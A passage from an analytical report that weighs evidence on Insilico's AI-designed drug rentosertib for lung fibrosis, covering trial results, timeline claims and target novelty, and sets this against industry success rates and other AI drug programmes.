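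The company's Chemistry42 software then helped design rentosertib. In mice with scarred lungs, the drug shrank the scarred area by more than half at the lowest dose and by more than three-quarters at higher ones. Healthy volunteers tolerated it well in the first trials.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Search for a target begins | About mid-2019 |
| Preclinical candidate | Around the end of 2020 |
| First dose in a healthy volunteer | November 2021 |
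| Phase 2a begins enrolling patients | June 2023 |
| Last patient finishes phase 2a | August 2024 |
| Phase 2a results published | June 2025 |
| Phase III announced | July 2026 |
| First phase III dose announced | September 2026 |

The first two dates are estimates. Insilico gives 18 months from the start of target discovery to the preclinical candidate, and Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF*, also by the company, gives 30 months from the start of the project to testing in people. About 25 months passed between the last phase 2a visit and the first phase 3 dose, longer than Insilico needed to find the target and design the drug.

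### What phase 2a found

The phase 2a trial enrolled 71 patients at 22 hospitals in China. They took rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. The trial's main aim was to check safety. Its secondary aims included measuring forced vital capacity (FVC), the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath, which falls as the lungs scar.

Patients who took 60 mg once a day gained an average of 98.4 mL, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 10.9 to 185.9 mL. Those on the placebo lost an average of 20.3 mL, with an interval from a loss of 116.1 mL to a gain of 75.6 mL. The 118.7 mL difference would be a large benefit, but combining the two intervals gives a rough range from 11 mL worse than placebo to 248 mL better, so the trial doesn't rule out that the drug had no effect.

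Some accounts overstate this result. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, a 2026 review, calls the 98.4 mL a statistically significant improvement over placebo, but it is the change from the patients' starting point. *ERS Congress 2025*, a conference summary, gives the treatment group's gain as 188 mL, but that was the gain in a subgroup who were taking no other drug against scarring.

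With groups this small, one unusual patient can change the average. Two patients, one of them in the placebo group, had FVC readings before treatment that differed by more than 600 mL between visits. An error of 600 mL in one of the 17 placebo patients would shift that group's average by about 35 mL. The researchers sensibly repeated the analysis without these two patients.

Patients who dropped out are a bigger problem. Buntz (2025) reports in *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results* that only 12 of the 18 patients on the highest dose (67 per cent) completed the treatment, compared with 88 per cent of those on placebo. One of the analyses filled in missing results by assuming that patients with missing data would have done about as well as similar patients who stayed. If the patients who left were doing worse than that, the analysis makes the drug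 look better than it is.

The table gives the side effects reported by AJMC, a journal on managed care.

| | Placebo | 30 mg once a day | 30 mg twice a day | 60 mg once a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 17 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Any adverse event | 70.6% | 72.2% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Patients with a serious event | 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

In its June 2025 release, Insilico Medicine called serious adverse events "rare", but seven of 18 is not rare. The trial's investigators claimed only that serious events *related to the treatment* were uncommon and similar across the groups. The difference between seven and three could easily be chance. The liver results are a clearer warning, because seven patients stopped treatment due to liver injury or poor liver function. Four of them were also taking nintedanib, a standard IPF drug.

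It's also unclear whether rentosertib helps people who already take a standard drug, as about half the participants did. Insilico described a similar trend with and without those drugs. Simon Cruwys, a pharmacologist outside the trial, saw no added benefit from the combination and told Saintsing, in *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment*, "I'd want to explain why they're not seeing additivity." The averages support Cruwys. Patients on the highest dose gained 98.4 mL on average, so if half of them took no standard drug and gained 187.8 mL, the other half gained only about 9 mL.

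Several IPF drugs have looked good at this stage. *ERS Congress 2025* describes buloxibutid, which acts on a different protein. Patients on it gained 23 mL of lung capacity over 36 weeks, while a comparison group lost 114 mL. An earlier drug, pamrevlumab, slowed the loss of lung capacity in a phase II trial of 103 patients and then failed in a phase III trial of 356.

### The phase III trial

Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that Insilico decided to skip phase IIb, normally a larger trial to settle the dose, and go to phase III in China. In July, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the phase III trial would enrol 320 patients at 47 centres and treat them for 52 weeks. Its main measure is how fast FVC falls over the year. The company reported the first dose on 9 September (Insilico Medicine (2026)), so there are no results yet.

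If the centres recruit at the same rate as in phase 2a, enrolment will take about 19 months. The last patient would then finish in the spring of 2029, ten years after Insilico began looking for a target.

McTiernan (2026), in *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*, compares the design with that of the trial behind nerandomilast, an IPF drug that the FDA approved in October 2025. In nerandomilast's 12-week phase II trial, patients who took no other IPF drug gained about 6 mL. In phase III, patients on the higher dose lost an average of 115 mL over a year, but the drug still slowed the decline, since patients on placebo lost 184 mL. Rentosertib's early gain will probably shrink too, and a slower decline than on placebo would count as success.

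Nerandomilast's trial had 1,177 patients, though, almost four times as many as Insilico plans to enrol. If rentosertib worked as well as nerandomilast, Insilico's trial would have only about a 60 per cent chance of showing a significant benefit. This assumes that Insilico divides its patients equally between drug and placebo, and that their results vary as much as in the nerandomilast trial. The trial is large enough to detect the effect phase 2a suggested, but it could miss a smaller one that would still matter to patients.

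A positive result would be good evidence for TNIK, but part of the benefit might come from blocking other kinases involved in scarring, which rentosertib also does at higher concentrations. Other experiments point to TNIK itself. When Insilico's researchers lowered TNIK in lung cancer cells, they saw changes similar to those the drug caused. In *TRAF2 regulates the progression of pulmonary fibrosis through β-catenin-Snail signaling pathway*, a different TNIK inhibitor reduced scarring in mice with radiation-damaged lungs.

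### Was TNIK a new target?

Biologists had known about TNIK for years, although Insilico calls it a "novel AI-identified target". It helps switch on genes in the Wnt pathway, which controls cell growth and is overactive in many cancers. According to BioWorld, researchers had already proposed it as a target in colorectal cancer and later in lung, breast and ovarian cancers. A 2026 review, *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, uses rentosertib as a success story and calls TNIK "a well-characterized target".

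Before Insilico's work, researchers had also shown that a TNIK inhibitor could stop lung cancer cells from undergoing a change that occurs in fibrosis, or scarring. A specialist could have connected these facts without software.

Insilico accepts most of this but replies that nobody had tried to treat IPF by blocking TNIK. The company says earlier papers had linked the protein to scarring pathways only "tangentially", and that existing IPF drugs act on other kinds of protein. It also published its method in 2024, partly to persuade sceptics, according to Fierce Biotech's *Insilico 'pulls back the curtain' on AI drug discovery process*.

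The company's reply is fair but incomplete. TNIK was a new target for IPF, and choosing it took some judgment because many other proteins also had loose links to scarring. But the example doesn't show that PandaOmics can find a disease gene that biologists had overlooked. Cruwys made the related point to Saintsing that Insilico had searched the same pathways and datasets as the rest of the industry and tested its drug in the same animal models.

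A result like TNIK in gastroesophageal cancer would still be useful to Insilico and MSK, as long as they described it accurately, as a new use for a known target.

*Precision oncology in the age of AI* argues that TNIK's role in cancer also gives rentosertib some relevance to oncology. That relevance is limited because the trials measure lung function, and because tumour cells mutate and compete in a way that scar tissue doesn't, so a tumour can evolve resistance to a drug.

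### What the 12 to 18 months cover

Insilico advertises a timeline of 12 to 18 months, which ends when it chooses a preclinical candidate, before the main safety studies and any trial. A company article gives the average as 13 months.

The announcement of the MSK agreement puts the conventional time at 4.5 years, while the releases of June 2025 and July 2026 put it at 2.5 to 4 years. If Insilico takes 15 months, it saves 39 months by the first figure and between 15 and 33 by the second. The number of candidates the company nominated from 2021 to 2024 also differs, with 22 in the 2025 release and 20 in the MSK announcement.

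The 4.5 years probably come from a widely used model that Steven Paul and colleagues at Eli Lilly published in 2010. They allowed one year to find hits, one and a half to turn them into leads and two to refine the leads. Their estimate starts after a company has chosen a target, while the timelines for some of Insilico's projects include the search for one. The comparison may therefore understate Insilico's speed on projects like rentosertib.

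In Paul's model, the later stages add nine years: one for safety studies, six and a half for trials, and one and a half for the application and the regulator's review. Cutting the first 4.5 years to 15 months would shorten the whole process by only about a quarter, from 13.5 years to a little over ten. That would be a real gain for patients, but only if the drug works.

Outsiders can't easily check the figures. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* repeats the 18-month figure for rentosertib, along with a cost of about $150,000, and warns that both come from the industry. The cost is hard to believe if it covers the chemistry and animal experiments as well as the computing.

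Insilico has also reported that 100 per cent of its candidates went on to the "IND-enabling stage". At this stage a company runs the safety studies it needs for permission to start a trial, so the figure includes any drugs that went on to fail those studies. By July 2026 the company had nominated 31 candidates, and regulators had cleared 13 for trials. Many of the other 18 may be too recent to have been cleared.

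### The odds for ten targets

The US trade group BIO tracked thousands of drug programmes from 2011 to 2020 and calculated how often they moved from one stage to the next. The table applies BIO's cancer rates to ten drugs entering phase I.

| Stage | Share that succeeds | Drugs left |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 48.8% | 4.9 |
| Phase II | 24.6% | 1.2 |
| Phase III | 47.7% | 0.57 |
| Regulatory review | 92.0% | 0.53 |

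The overall success rate is 5.3 per cent. At that rate, the chance that regulators approve at least one of ten drugs is about 42 per cent. Phase II has the lowest success rate of any stage, which fits the idea that many drugs fail because their targets were wrong, although weak drugs and badly chosen patients also contribute.

In Paul's model, about 35 per cent of projects with a chosen target reach phase I. Ten targets would therefore yield, on average, three or four drugs in trials and 0.19 approvals. The chance of at least one approval would be about 17 per cent, and it would take 37 targets to make at least one more likely than not.

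These figures are only a guide. Paul's estimates are old and cover all diseases. They also describe targets that a company had already decided to pursue, so ten genes straight from a ranking would do worse. The calculation also assumes that each target succeeds or fails independently, but if all ten were in the same growth pathway, they might well succeed or fail together.

Selecting patients by biomarker can improve a drug's chance of approval. BIO found that programmes that did this had a 15.9 per cent chance of getting from phase I to approval, about twice the rate of other programmes. The figure covers all diseases, and companies may use biomarkers mostly for drugs they already understand well. Still, it's a good reason for the partners to look for a biomarker along with each target, and MSK's treatment records should help.

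### Genetic evidence

Another way to improve the odds is to choose targets with support from human genetics. Eric Minikel and colleagues compared drug programmes with and without such support in *Nature* in 2024. A programme counted as supported if variants or mutations in the target's gene were linked to the disease the drug was meant to treat, or to a very similar one. They measured the effect as

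relative success = success rate with genetic support ÷ success rate without it

where success means getting from phase I to the market. The answer was 2.6. In cancer, they also looked at mutations that tumours acquire during a person's life, and support from these gave a figure of about 2.3.

If cancer drugs without genetic support succeeded 5 per cent of the time, those with support would succeed 11.5 per cent of the time. Most supported drugs would still fail, but the chance of at least one approval from ten drugs would rise from 40 to about 70 per cent. Few choices a company can make before a trial have such a large effect.

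There are reasons to expect less in GEC. Some of the mutated genes, such as *CDH1*, give a drug nothing to block. Companies have already tried targeting the genes with the best evidence, so the remaining supported targets may be harder to use.

Genetics is also little help with some of the best surface targets. A company that required genetic support might have rejected claudin 18.2, because its gene is normal in most of the tumours that display the protein. The partners would do better to require genetic or gene-knockout evidence only for proteins inside the cell.

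### What happened to other companies' drugs

Other companies have taken AI-assisted choices into trials, with mixed results.

| Company | Drug and disease | What AI helped to choose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenevolentAI | BEN-2293, eczema | Target | Failed in phase 2a in 2023 |
| BenevolentAI | Baricitinib, Covid-19 | New use for an approved drug | Reduced deaths; FDA approval in 2022 |
| Recursion | REC-994, malformed blood vessels in the brain | New use for a known compound | Stopped in 2025 |
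| Recursion | REC-4881, inherited bowel polyps | New use for an existing drug candidate | Fewer polyps in a small trial |
| Exscientia | EXS-21546, cancer | Molecule for a known target | Stopped in 2023 |

BEN-2293 is the closest comparison with rentosertib. BenevolentAI used its software to pick a family of receptors involved in itch and inflammation, and made a cream that blocks them. The cream was safe, but it didn't relieve itch or inflammation better than a placebo, even though the biological rationale was plausible and the drug was well made.

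The same company succeeded with baricitinib, an arthritis pill that its researchers proposed in February 2020 after searching for approved drugs that might help against the new coronavirus. In the British RECOVERY trial of more than 8,000 patients, 12 per cent of those on baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 14 per cent of the others. This result is the best argument for the many "novel" targets on Insilico's lists that already have drugs.

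Recursion photographs cells after disabling genes or adding compounds, and uses machine learning to find compounds that make diseased cells look healthy again. REC-994 came from this kind of search. After a year of treatment, brain scans of patients on the higher dose suggested a possible benefit, but it was no longer seen with longer follow-up, and Recursion stopped the programme in May 2025. It dropped two other drugs at the same time, one for a rare nerve tumour syndrome and one for a bowel infection.

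REC-4881 has done better so far. People with an inherited fault in the gene *APC* grow hundreds of bowel polyps, some of which can turn into cancer. In a dozen patients who took the drug for 13 weeks, the number or size of polyps fell by a median of 43 per cent. The trial had no placebo group, but polyps in this disease rarely shrink by themselves, so the result is encouraging.

Exscientia stopped developing EXS-21546 after concluding that a dose high enough to work would probably be too toxic. This isn't evidence against AI-chosen targets, because the drug's target was already popular with cancer companies. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, succeeded in two phase III trials in December 2025. Its chemists relied heavily on software to design the molecule, but its target, TYK2, already had strong support from human genetics. Its success is good evidence for computer-aided chemistry, but not evidence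 about AI's ability to choose targets.

The largest tally so far covers drugs and vaccines that AI companies had taken into trials by the end of 2023. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted 21 successes among the 24 that had completed phase I, a much higher rate than usual. In phase II, 4 of 10 succeeded. Buntz describes this as roughly the same rate as for conventional drugs, but with only ten drugs, the true rate could be anywhere from 12 to 74 per cent. The tally also combines new targets, old targets and new uses for existing drugs.

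The pattern roughly fits the idea that AI has improved chemistry more than biology. Better-designed molecules should do well in phase I, which mainly tests safety, but drugs aimed at the wrong target should still fail in phase II. Ten drugs are too few to confirm this, and rentosertib's phase III trial will add only one more result, in a disease very different from GEC.
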